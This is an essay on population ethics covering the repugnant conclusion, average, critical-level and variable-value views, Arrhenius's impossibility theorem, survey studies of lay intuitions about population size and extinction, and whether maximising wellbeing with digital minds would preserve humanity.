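Most of the rival theories deny that the additions are harmless. People who think that adding good lives is neutral, as on the person-affecting views in the previous section, can deny that the final population is better than A. But if A+ is neither better nor worse than A, they can't say that the final population is worse than A.

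### Dividing a fixed stock of resources

The mere addition argument adds people without making anyone else worse off. But when a civilisation has a fixed stock of matter and energy, whatever it gives to new people it can't give to the others. In an illustration with invented numbers, there are 400 units of resources, and a life that gets x units has wellbeing of √x − 1. A life needs one unit to reach zero wellbeing, and each further unit adds less than the one before.

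If n people share the resources equally, each gets 400/n units, and their total wellbeing is 20√n − n.

| People | Units each | Wellbeing each | Total | Total above a level of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| 25 | 16 | 3 | 75 | 50 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 400 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −400 |

Total wellbeing is greatest with 100 people. With 400 people, every life would be neutral and the total would be zero. If every life must be above zero, the largest possible population is 399, with a total of about half a unit. So the total view favours a much smaller population than maximising headcount does. The last column counts only wellbeing above a "critical level" of 1, and by that measure the best population is 25.

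Having more resources doesn't change how much each person should get. With 400 billion units, the total view favours 100 billion people, still with 4 units each. Reaching more galaxies is therefore a reason to have more people, but not to give each person fewer resources.

The result changes if lives need fewer resources. In this example, the wellbeing of each person in the population with the greatest total always equals the number subtracted in the formula. Suppose that number fell from 1 to 0.01, as might roughly happen with digital minds that need no food or housing. The same 400 units would then give the greatest total when divided among a million people with wellbeing of 0.01 each. This comes very close to the repugnant conclusion without assuming an unlimited population. Whether a real civilisation would face such a choice depends on how the resources needed for a minimally good life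 compare with those needed for a rich one, which nobody knows.

### The average view

If a population's value is its average wellbeing, Q, the argument fails at the first addition, because the added people lower the average from 80 to 56. In the resources example, the average view favours one person with all 400 units.

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023) in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, defends judging societies by their average wellbeing. He treats utilitarianism as a political philosophy about how a community should distribute what it has. He argues that when a family is deciding whether to have another child, the child should count equally with everyone else if it is born, but it makes no sense to give weight to a child who won't exist. He also thinks that if we had to choose a society to live in without knowing who we would be, we would choose the one with the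 highest average, and that people who never exist have no part in the choice.

Ranking populations by average wellbeing gives strange results when some lives are bad. If the only person alive suffers terribly, with a wellbeing of −100, then creating a million more people who suffer at −99 raises the average. A theory on which this is an improvement fails to reflect why suffering matters.

Averaging also implies the "sadistic conclusion", that it can be better to add people whose lives are bad than people whose lives are good. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives an example with ten existing people, each with a wellbeing of 10. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, but adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. The average view therefore favours creating the person whose life is not worth living.

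Another objection is that if the average covers everybody who ever lives, whether a couple today would improve the world by having a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The more happy Egyptians there were, the happier the child has to be to raise the average. Yet the Egyptians' wellbeing seems plainly irrelevant to the couple's decision.

The philosopher Kalle Grill proposed averaging wellbeing within each generation and then adding up the averages, which would leave the Egyptians out. Tarsney and colleagues show that this can favour making everyone worse off. Suppose two people with wellbeing levels of 21 and 31 are born in one generation, and a third with a level of 11 is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second generation and everyone loses one unit of wellbeing, the averages become 30 and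 15, which sum to 45, even though the same three people exist and each is worse off.

### Critical levels

Additive theories make the Egyptians irrelevant because each life contributes its own amount of value, regardless of who else exists. The total view is additive, and so is the critical-level view, which gives a population the value N × (Q − α). Here N is the number of people, Q is their average wellbeing, and α is the level of wellbeing that a new life must exceed to make the world better. If α is zero, the critical-level view is the same as the total view.

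With a critical level of 10, the mere addition argument works for five rounds, up to 320 billion people with wellbeing of about 19. In the sixth round, the people added would have wellbeing of 7.6, which is below the critical level, so adding them would make things worse. Stopping there seems reasonable, at least compared with staying at ten billion or continuing to 655 trillion.

The drawback of a critical level of 10 is that lives between 0 and 10 are good for the people who live them but make the world worse. Suppose one million people live in torment at −90. Each contributes −100, for a total of −100 million. A population of 101 million people at 9, all with lives worth living, has a value of −101 million and is therefore worse. Enough lives even slightly below the critical level are worse than any population in torment. For a civilisation about to create 10³⁸ people, getting the level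 slightly wrong would turn the best thing it could do into one of the worst.

Lowering the level reduces the problem but brings back the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers replace the single level with a critical range, so that adding a life within the range makes the world neither better nor worse. If the range includes neutral lives and extends up to lives that are clearly worthwhile, this avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. But if enough lives fall within the range, two worlds become incomparable, so the theory can't rank A above a vast population of barely good lives, which people who find the repugnant conclusion obviously false usually want to do.

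### Variable value

A compromise between valuing total wellbeing and valuing average wellbeing is to let extra people count for less as the population grows. Greaves motivates this with the thought that adding a happy person seems more worthwhile if only ten people will ever live than if 100 billion will. Variable-value views multiply average wellbeing, Q, by a function g(N) of population size, N, that rises towards a ceiling. For example, g(N) could be N / (N + 100 billion). Doubling a small population then nearly doubles its value. Once there are trillions of people, doubling their number adds almost nothing.

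The table compares the theories on the evenly levelled populations in the mere addition series.

| View | Value | Best population in the series |
|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | none, since each is better than the last |
| Average | Q | 10 billion at 80 |
| Critical level of 10 | N × (Q − 10) | 320 billion at about 19 |
| Variable value | Q × N / (N + 100 billion) | 160 billion at about 25 |

Variable-value views become averaging views for large populations, so they bring back the sadistic conclusion and the objection about the Egyptians. A defender can instead let only good lives lose value as their number grows, and count every bad life in full. But then size alone can turn a good civilisation into a bad one. If one life in a million is miserable, the good lives may easily outweigh the bad ones while the civilisation is small. As it grows with the same proportions, the value of the good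 lives levels off while the badness of the miserable ones keeps increasing, until the whole is worse than nothing. The Saturation View, a related proposal, gives extra lives less value when they resemble lives that already exist.

### Arrhenius's theorem

In 2000, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that these failures are not just bad luck. His theorem concerns theories that rank populations by the wellbeing of their members and meet three modest conditions:

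- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.
- If it would be bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it would be at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
- Adding enough people with excellent lives, along with one person whose life is slightly bad, is at least as good as adding the same number of people whose lives are all barely good.

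Any theory that meets these conditions must imply the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, or that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total wellbeing. The proof covers theories nobody has thought of yet, so a new theory can avoid all three implications only by giving up one of the conditions or the assumption that "better than" produces a consistent ranking.

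The theorem doesn't show which bad result is least bad. A total utilitarian will say the repugnant conclusion is, because accepting it lets her keep everything else.

### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Michael Huemer defended that choice in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008). He argues that the premises behind the conclusion are more certain than our dislike of it, and that the dislike is unreliable. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, summarise his reasons for distrusting that dislike. We have no intuitive grasp of enormous numbers, and we are bad at seeing how many small amounts add up. We may imagine ourselves living in the populations we compare, which gives us a selfish reason to prefer the one with better lives. We may also treat lives "barely worth living" as if they were bad.

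We can test the worry about large numbers by shrinking the example. Dividing both populations by 100 million leaves a village of 100 people with wellbeing of 80 and a city of about 6.6 million people with wellbeing of 0.8. Most of us can picture both, and it still isn't obvious that the city is better. So large numbers probably don't explain the whole reaction, though surveys would test this better than any one reader's response.

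The point about barely good lives is harder to dismiss. Parfit's illustration was a life with nothing but muzak and potatoes, and many readers will suspect that such a life is below zero. If it is, they are right to reject a world full of such lives, but the argument concerns lives above zero. A life at 0.8 could also have plenty of love and achievement, almost cancelled out by pain and grief. Zuber and colleagues mention that such lives may not be much worse than ours. In that case, the enormous population would seem familiar rather than dreary, and A would seem strange.

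The 2021 statement has 29 signatories, including Greaves, Broome, Ord and MacAskill. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that other features of a theory matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about the reasons for their joint claims. The statement therefore shouldn't be cited as expert support for filling the universe with barely good lives, but it does count against rejecting the total view solely because it implies the repugnant conclusion.

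Parfit had moved some way in the same direction. In a paper published in 2017, he called part of his earlier reasoning a mistake, saying that we can't reject strong arguments merely because we find their conclusions implausible. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't help total utilitarians in particular, because a defender of critical levels could say the same about the sadistic conclusion.

### Whether impossible cases count

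John Quiggin objects that Parfit's arguments rest on situations that could not exist in any actual political community. One is a world whose only inhabitant is slightly happier than the members of a large population, so the average view ranks it higher. Quiggin replies that no such world is possible, because humans are social animals and castaways don't live well. He sees the real choice as between letting families have the number of children they want, which may mean a shrinking population with rising living standards, and pushing for a growing population with worse lives. He would encourage people to have more children only if the population fell so far that modern civilisation became hard to sustain, perhaps at around 100 million.

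This is a fair point about population policy, and it explains why nobody proposes acting on the average view by keeping one person alive. But it doesn't favour averaging over totals, because if impossible cases can't count against the average view, they can't count against the total view either, and the repugnant conclusion is also an impossible case. Some of Zuber and colleagues use its impossibility to defend theories that imply it, since those theories may never recommend anything repugnant in practice.

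The cases are also more feasible for a civilisation that can settle other galaxies. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans at once, over a hundred million times the 655 trillion people at the end of the mere addition series. Whether those people had good lives or barely good ones would depend on how the civilisation chose to divide its resources.

### What everyone else in the universe has to do with it

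Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that people who reject additive theories often still can't ignore the size of the reachable universe. This is because our choices never determine the whole population. There is always a background population that our choices don't affect, which includes everyone who has already died.

The averaging case takes a little algebra. Suppose the background contains Z people with average wellbeing c, and we add n people with average wellbeing q. The overall average then changes by

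n × (q − c) / (Z + n).

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is almost exactly Z whatever we choose. So the best option is the one with the greatest n × (q − c), which is the critical-level formula with c as the critical level. An average utilitarian should therefore choose as if she held an additive view when the background population is large enough. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for variable-value views and for several egalitarian theories, though at least one egalitarian theory is an exception.

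In their example, ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. With no background population, the average view favours raising the existing people, however many new ones we could create, because no number of people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2. If there are also 10²⁰ animals with an average wellbeing of zero, the average view instead favours creating ten billion new people.

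That background figure is not outlandish. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, assuming 100 billion wild mammals alive at any time and one death per ten animals each year. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting mammals by lifespan and cortical neurons, to reflect some people's view that a mouse should count for much less than a human, still gives a total of about 10¹³ if mice are taken as typical.

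They then calculate how much an average utilitarian should sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe that would stop a large future population from existing. They assume there are ten billion people now, with average wellbeing of 1, and that without a catastrophe there will be 10¹⁷ future people, with average wellbeing of 2. They set the background population's average wellbeing at zero and the chance of catastrophe at one half. Each exchange rate in the table is the loss of average wellbeing in the present generation that a small reduction in risk would justify, divided by the size of the reduction.

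| View | Background population | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 2 |
| Average | 10¹³ | about 4,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | about 20 million |
| Critical level of zero | any size | 20 million |

At a rate of 20 million, reducing the risk by one in a billion would justify lowering everyone's wellbeing by 0.02, or 2%. With no background, the same reduction in risk would justify a loss of only two billionths. In the middle case, the rate depends on how large the background is compared with the present generation, and increasing the future population barely changes it.

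If the only background is past life on Earth, filling the reachable universe falls under the middle case. If 10²⁰ past animals had wellbeing of zero, adding 10²² people with wellbeing of 80 would bring the overall average to 79.2, and adding 10³⁸ would bring it to almost exactly 80. An average utilitarian therefore gets 99% of the possible benefit from the first 10²² people. A civilisation could produce that many by keeping ten billion people around each of 100,000 stars for a billion years, if each person lived for a century. So the average utilitarian has a strong reason to spread to other stars, but hardly any reason to use all of the reachable universe's stars, of which there are at least 10²¹.

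Life elsewhere could change this. Tarsney and Thomas note that the whole universe is at least 154 times larger than the part we can reach. If civilisations arise independently in many places, over 99% of them are out of reach, and together they could outnumber anyone we might create. The average view would then give about the same answers as a critical-level view, even for choices on the largest scale, with the critical level set by the average wellbeing of these aliens. Filling our galaxies with people at 80 would make the universe worse if the aliens average 90, but much better if they average 20. Nobody has any evidence about whether these civilisations exist or how high their wellbeing is.

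The same reasoning undermines the main attraction of averaging. If the background population is large and its average wellbeing is zero, the average view implies that adding enough barely good lives is better than adding a smaller number of wonderful ones. If the background average is above zero, it can be better to add people in torment than to add many people whose lives are good but below that average. The average view implies both results, in different circumstances, whereas an additive view has to accept a version of only one. Tarsney and Thomas think that the average wellbeing of wild animals is probably close to zero, because most have short lives and many die in infancy. They add that it is plausibly negative, at least on a hedonist view of wellbeing. The result is then even worse, because adding enough people with slightly bad lives could be better than adding people with good ones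 (Tarsney and Thomas 2022, *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, the preprint of the same paper).

An average utilitarian might reply that only people she can affect should count. But then it is hard to say why she should raise an average that leaves out most of the world, and the view can set people with identical values against each other. Suppose two average utilitarians act one after the other, and each ignores lives that are already over. The first can create a person with wellbeing 0, who will be gone before the second acts, or a person at −1, who will still be alive. The second can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the person at −1 is there, the second agent will create the three people, because that makes the average 3.5 rather than 2.5. Otherwise she will create the one person at 6. The first agent foresees this, so she expects an overall average of 3.5 if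 she creates the person at −1 and 3 if she creates the person at 0. She therefore creates the person at −1, although the person at 0 followed by three people at 5 would have been better by both agents' standards.

If the background population does count, other people can add to it to manipulate average utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can exchange messages but can't otherwise interact. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and wellbeing close to zero, and send proof that they had done so. With enough of these animals, the average across both galaxies would be near zero, and the average utilitarians would start choosing almost exactly as total utilitarians do. The average utilitarians couldn't influence the Andromedans in the same way, because on the total view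 the value of a new life doesn't depend on who else exists.

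## What people say about population size when asked

Philosophers mostly test theories of population against their own reactions to invented cases. Psychologists have begun asking people who have probably never read any population ethics about similar cases. The answers are evidence about human values in the literal sense of what people say they value.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments on paid American volunteers. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 people, but the recruitment figures for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 stayed in the analysis. The volunteers came from survey websites, so they don't represent Americans or humanity as a whole.

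### Whether one more happy person is an improvement

Two of the experiments tested whether people are neutral about adding extra people. The researchers described a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, through a neutral 0 to +100, the best bliss imaginable. Participants rated how adding one person would change a world, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). The first row of the table comes from 157 people and the other two rows from 369.

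| World before the addition | Person at +100 | Person at 0 | Person at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million neutral people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Nobody | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

According to Caviola and colleagues, moral philosophers generally find it intuitive that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad, but their participants did not. The participants thought a happy person improved the world about as much as a miserable one made it worse, so they also did not show the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives.

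The rating fell from 5.64 to 4.74, whereas on the total view a happy person adds as much value to a full world as to an empty one. The fall fits a variable-value view, on which each extra person adds less value as the population grows. But people were asked how much better "this world" had become, so they may have been judging the change relative to the size of the world.

Other surveys found weaker support for creating happy people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not better) to 7 (definitely better), which is close to the midpoint. The economist Dean Spears asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that both the child's happiness and its suffering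 would be morally relevant, and only 15% thought that suffering alone would be. But someone can think the child's happiness is a relevant reason to have the child without thinking that the couple would do anything wrong by deciding not to.

### How large a happy civilisation should be

In another experiment, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. The researchers told them that there would be several Earth-like planets and no trouble with resources, the environment or overpopulation. About half compared happy civilisations and the rest unhappy ones, and then everyone compared neutral ones. Ratings above 4 favour the larger civilisation.

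| Choice of population | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

The average view predicts a rating of 4, meaning no preference, for every pair, because the two civilisations are equally happy. The total view predicts that people will always favour the larger happy civilisation. They did when the populations were in the thousands, but when they were in the billions, people slightly preferred the smaller one.

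Ratings fall in all three columns as population size grows, including the neutral one, so much of the fall probably reflects a dislike of huge civilisations rather than a judgement about happiness. Compared with neutral lives, happy lives raised the ratings by only 0.2 to 0.5 points, while unhappy lives lowered them by 1.2 to 1.6.

Participants asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation gave a median answer of 1.5 million, about the population of one large city. They could have assumed that other human populations existed elsewhere, so this doesn't mean they wanted humanity to shrink to that size. Several mentioned overcrowding in their comments, despite the instructions. The median ideal size for an unhappy civilisation was 100 rather than zero, perhaps because people want humanity to continue even when its members are miserable.

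Spears also found limited support for larger populations. He asked people to rank populations of "10 billion" and "many more" at different levels of wellbeing. When everyone had an excellent life, 46% thought the larger population was better, and 35% thought so when everyone had a good life. When the lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population.

Moorhouse and MacAskill write that people today don't find it at all intuitive that a society would be better if it had more people, all else equal. That seems about right for societies of billions, but not for societies of a few thousand. If we take these intuitions literally, people value additional happy lives but don't want as many as possible.

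### Averages against totals

Most participants cared a great deal about average wellbeing. They strongly preferred a group of 4,000 people with a wellbeing of 60 to a group of 6,000 with a wellbeing of 40, although both groups have the same total. Only 47% of the 825 people in this experiment recognised that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly showed the same preference.

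In a further experiment, the totals differed. Participants chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people, each with a wellbeing of 100, and a larger one with lower wellbeing. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. The table gives the answers of the 213 people who considered happy civilisations. Ratings above 4 again favour the larger civilisation.

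| Larger civilisation | Total, compared with 1,000 people at 100 | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

On average, people would accept a loss of 10 points of wellbeing to have a hundred times as many people, but not a loss of 50 points to have a million times as many, even on reflection. The researchers didn't ask about a world of lives barely worth living, but people would probably have rejected that too.

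Some of the resistance may come from misreading the scale. The researchers excluded 159 people who misunderstood level 0, 96 of whom thought that somebody at 0 would feel extremely unhappy. Including them gave the same pattern of results. Still, anybody who leans towards that reading will think of a life at 50 as mediocre, when it is meant to be halfway between neutral and the best bliss imaginable.

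The last experiment closely resembles the first step of the mere addition argument. One civilisation had 1,000 people at 100. The other had the same 1,000, plus another 1,000 at 10, 50 or 90 who lived too far away ever to meet them. When the extra people were at 10, participants preferred the world without them, with an average of 2.71 for gut reactions and 3.39 after reflection. If they were right, the mere addition argument would fail at this first step.

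Their answers about unhappy worlds make that judgement hard to trust. Participants compared a world of 1,000 people at −100 with a world containing the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −90. They leaned towards the second world, where the average is better only because there are 1,000 more people in torment. Yet when asked in general terms whether it is good or bad for such people to come into existence, they typically said it is bad. About 35% of those who considered unhappy worlds gave opposite answers to the general question and the concrete ones.

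### How much happiness makes up for suffering

The same researchers asked what share of a world's 1,000 inhabitants would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. When happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness felt like torture, the average answer from people who considered a whole population was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

People may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. The researchers therefore told another group that the two experiences were mild and equally intense, and that the inhabitants would regard an hour of each, taken together, as neutral. The average fell to 62%. The most common answer was 51%, which is what a total utilitarian would say.

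Another version varied the intensity of each experience. The last column below gives the total view's break-even point, taking "mild" as 1 and "extreme" as 100.

| Happiness | Unhappiness | Average answer | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% |

The answers moved in the right direction, but by far too little. If "mild" meant 10 instead of 1, the middle two figures in the last column would still be 91% and 9%. In the second row, people who supposedly give extra weight to suffering asked for fewer happy people than a total utilitarian would. They can't have been multiplying numbers of people by intensity, so their answers shouldn't be read as a precise exchange rate.

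People are more cautious about creating a world than about judging one. In an earlier pilot study, all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of beneficiaries would change their minds. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a larger study in which people wanted roughly 100 happy inhabitants for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a world. A settlement with 99 happy members for each miserable one would easily count as better than nothing, but it would be borderline for someone deciding whether to create it.

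### Extinction and a very good future

Parfit proposed comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the bigger difference between the first two, but he saw it between the last two, because only extinction ends humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues asked people to make a similar comparison between no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. The table gives the share who agreed with Parfit, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

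| Version of the question | Britons (1,251) | Americans (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

A short reminder that humanity could have a long future doubled the proportion of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad even without the reminder.

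The very good future lasts a very long time and has no war, crime or sadness. After the 80% catastrophe, humanity recovers only to its original size. A long future at that size would still contain a huge number of people in total, so the answers are consistent with the total view. But someone who cares about knowledge, art or the survival of the species would give the same answers. This version's description of extinction mentions the loss of all human knowledge and culture, so people may have been reacting to that.

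More recent surveys suggest that people consider more than the number of lives when they think about human extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 2022 to 2024, in which about 69% of 185 Americans and 70% of 143 people in China said that extinction within the next century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

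Most people don't treat extinction as an overriding concern either. A separate group of 251 Americans ranked preventing it sixth out of eight issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In the first American survey, the median participant thought the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before reducing it became society's highest priority. Someone who accepted Bostrom's estimates of future lives would set the threshold far lower.

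None of these surveys asked whether a civilisation should settle other star systems, create vast numbers of digital minds or use every star it can reach. The Center for Reducing Suffering says studies that asked directly about space colonisation would be helpful. Until someone runs them, applying these results to such choices is a large extrapolation.

### Trouble with large numbers

People often respond weakly to the size of a problem, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay about the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If people give almost the same answer for a hundred times as many birds, we can't expect them to respond properly to the difference between 10²³ and 10³⁸ people.

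Choices between smaller, happier civilisations and larger, less happy ones show signs of this. Raising the larger civilisation's population from 100,000 to a billion, at the same wellbeing, moved the average rating by less than 0.3 points, while lowering its wellbeing from 90 to 70 moved it by 0.8 to 1.3.

Scope insensitivity doesn't explain everything. People preferred one billion happy people to ten billion, but if they had merely stopped noticing the difference, they would have been indifferent. When the people were unhappy, the preference for the smaller population became stronger as the numbers grew.

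Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. To help some of them appreciate the scale of extinction, the researchers first asked them the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But it didn't change how these people divided resources between extinction risk and issues such as healthcare, so understanding the scale better may not much change what people want done.

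### Whether the answers count against the total view

In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether utilitarianism or people's intuitions are at fault when the two clash. A total utilitarian has some good reasons to blame the intuitions. Participants often couldn't work out totals, and they preferred a world with more people in torment because its average was higher.

They may also have been answering an easier question by picturing the whole population as a single life, which would lead them to ignore how many people it contained. Participants gave almost the same answer when asked what share of a population had to be happy as when asked what share of one person's life did. The averages were 76% and 75% in one experiment, and 62% and 60% in another.

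People also moved towards totals when prompted to reflect, by about half a point in the choices between happy civilisations. This modestly supports the claim that people would accept the total view if they thought harder. The prompt was only a few sentences long, and participants still preferred 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50. Caviola and colleagues note that averages were easier to read off than totals in some of their questions, so people might intuitively favour totals where those are easier to see. David Reinstein, summing up two evaluations of the paper, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up.

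A poll of philosophers would help to show what people think after long reflection, though philosophers are an unusual group. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, none of them about population ethics.

Total utilitarians can't dismiss intuitions altogether, because their own view rests on them. No experiment could show that adding a happy life makes the world better, or that the trillionth such life counts for as much as the first. People believe these things because they seem right, or because they follow from other things that seem right.

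The survey answers support the first of those claims better than the second. Participants thought that adding one happy person improved the world, but they didn't prefer ten billion happy people to one billion. Anyone who cites the first answer to support the total view needs a specific reason to discount the second. Worry about overcrowding could be one, if a further experiment found that people stopped preferring a smaller civilisation once they had actually set that worry aside.

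## Whether maximising wellbeing would preserve what humans care about

Those who argue about population size mostly assume that the extra people will be roughly like us. A civilisation able to design minds from scratch could create minds unlike ours, and would have a strong reason to do so if it wanted the greatest total wellbeing.

### Wellbeing per unit of resources

With a fixed stock of matter and energy, total wellbeing is the amount of resources multiplied by the wellbeing each unit produces. A total utilitarian civilisation would therefore search for the arrangement that produces the most wellbeing per unit, then copy it until the resources ran out. The earlier example, which divided 400 units among human-like people, covers only a small part of that search because it varies the number of creatures but not the kind. The numbers below are invented to show what happens when the kind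 of creature can vary too.

| Design | Resources per mind | Wellbeing per mind | Wellbeing per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with a house and a garden | 1,000 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Digital copy of that human | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Tiny mind with mild pleasures | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Giant mind | 1 million | 2 billion | 2,000 |

A million units of resources would support a thousand humans with a total wellbeing of 80,000, or one giant mind with a total of 2 billion. In other cases, the tiny minds might have the highest total. Humans come last here because I chose the numbers that way, but there are reasons to expect something similar in reality.

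Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, list nine ways in which a digital mind could get more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. For example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind might also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, because computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

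Other ways concern what the mind is like. Evolution shaped our pleasures to help us reproduce, so we enjoy food less once we are full, and boredom reduces our enjoyment of almost everything else. An engineer could leave those limits out. If wellbeing is getting what you want, she could build a mind whose desires are already satisfied, such as a desire for there to be at least fourteen stars. If wellbeing includes friendship and achievement, she could build minds that keep up more and deeper friendships than we can and never lose motivation. Like Bostrom's estimate of simulated lives, the cases that rely on pleasure assume that computers can be conscious.

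Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others. The best use might be as large as a planet that lasts for aeons, or as small as a simple moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Their evidence from human experience is suggestive at most. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he meant it. Their argument from uncertainty is better, because if you think there is some chance that the best arrangement is a million times better than an ordinary good life, that chance alone makes the expected gap very large.

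### Many tiny minds or a few giant ones

Whether the best minds would be smaller or larger than ours depends on how quickly wellbeing grows with the cost of a mind. Suppose a mind that costs c units has wellbeing of cᵃ. With R units, we can build R/c of them, so the total is

R × cᵃ⁻¹.

If a is less than 1, the total rises as the minds shrink. With a = 0.5, for instance, a mind that uses a hundredth of the resources has a tenth of the wellbeing, so replacing one large mind with a hundred small ones multiplies the total by ten. The civilisation should therefore build the smallest minds that can have any wellbeing. If a is greater than 1, it should put everything into a few enormous minds.

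Human size would be best only if the curve bent at about our level, perhaps because awareness suddenly became much richer there. Shulman and Bostrom find this coincidence a little suspicious, though they allow that it would be less surprising on a theory that ties wellbeing to human nature. Our design probably wouldn't be ideal even if our size were, because much of the human cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people.

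Kraut (2024) describes "McTaggart's oyster", a creature that feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure, but lives for a very long time. According to the thesis he names after the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, after perhaps thousands of years the oyster will have had more wellbeing than the best human life of eighty-five or ninety years. If a year as an oyster is worth a thousandth of a wonderful human year, the oyster overtakes the human after about 90,000 years. Anyone who finds this absurd has to say that no amount of mild pleasure adds up to a great life. Some people give the same reply to the repugnant conclusion.

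Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any sacrifice than the rest of us lose by making it. Utilitarianism seems to require that we give it everything, including our lives. Derek Parfit replied that it's hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of extra people, whose combined claims would have the same effect.

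Shulman and Bostrom prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that they define it as an individual, but that the first way they list of becoming one is fast reproduction, which makes a group large without making any of its members efficient. This distinction doesn't matter to a total utilitarian, who counts only the sum of wellbeing. But someone who thinks that many small benefits can't outweigh one person's death could accept the claims of a single giant mind and still reject those of a trillion tiny ones.

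### What happens to the humans

Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish when we are no longer useful.

On the total view, keeping humans around would be a loss, even if a small one, because more efficient lives could produce more wellbeing from the same resources. If we kept 0.01% of the resources, total wellbeing would fall by only about 0.01%, but nothing would make up for that loss. Someone who wants humans to survive in such a world therefore needs another reason, such as a right to life, loyalty to our own kind, or the belief that human lives have a value that more efficient lives lack.

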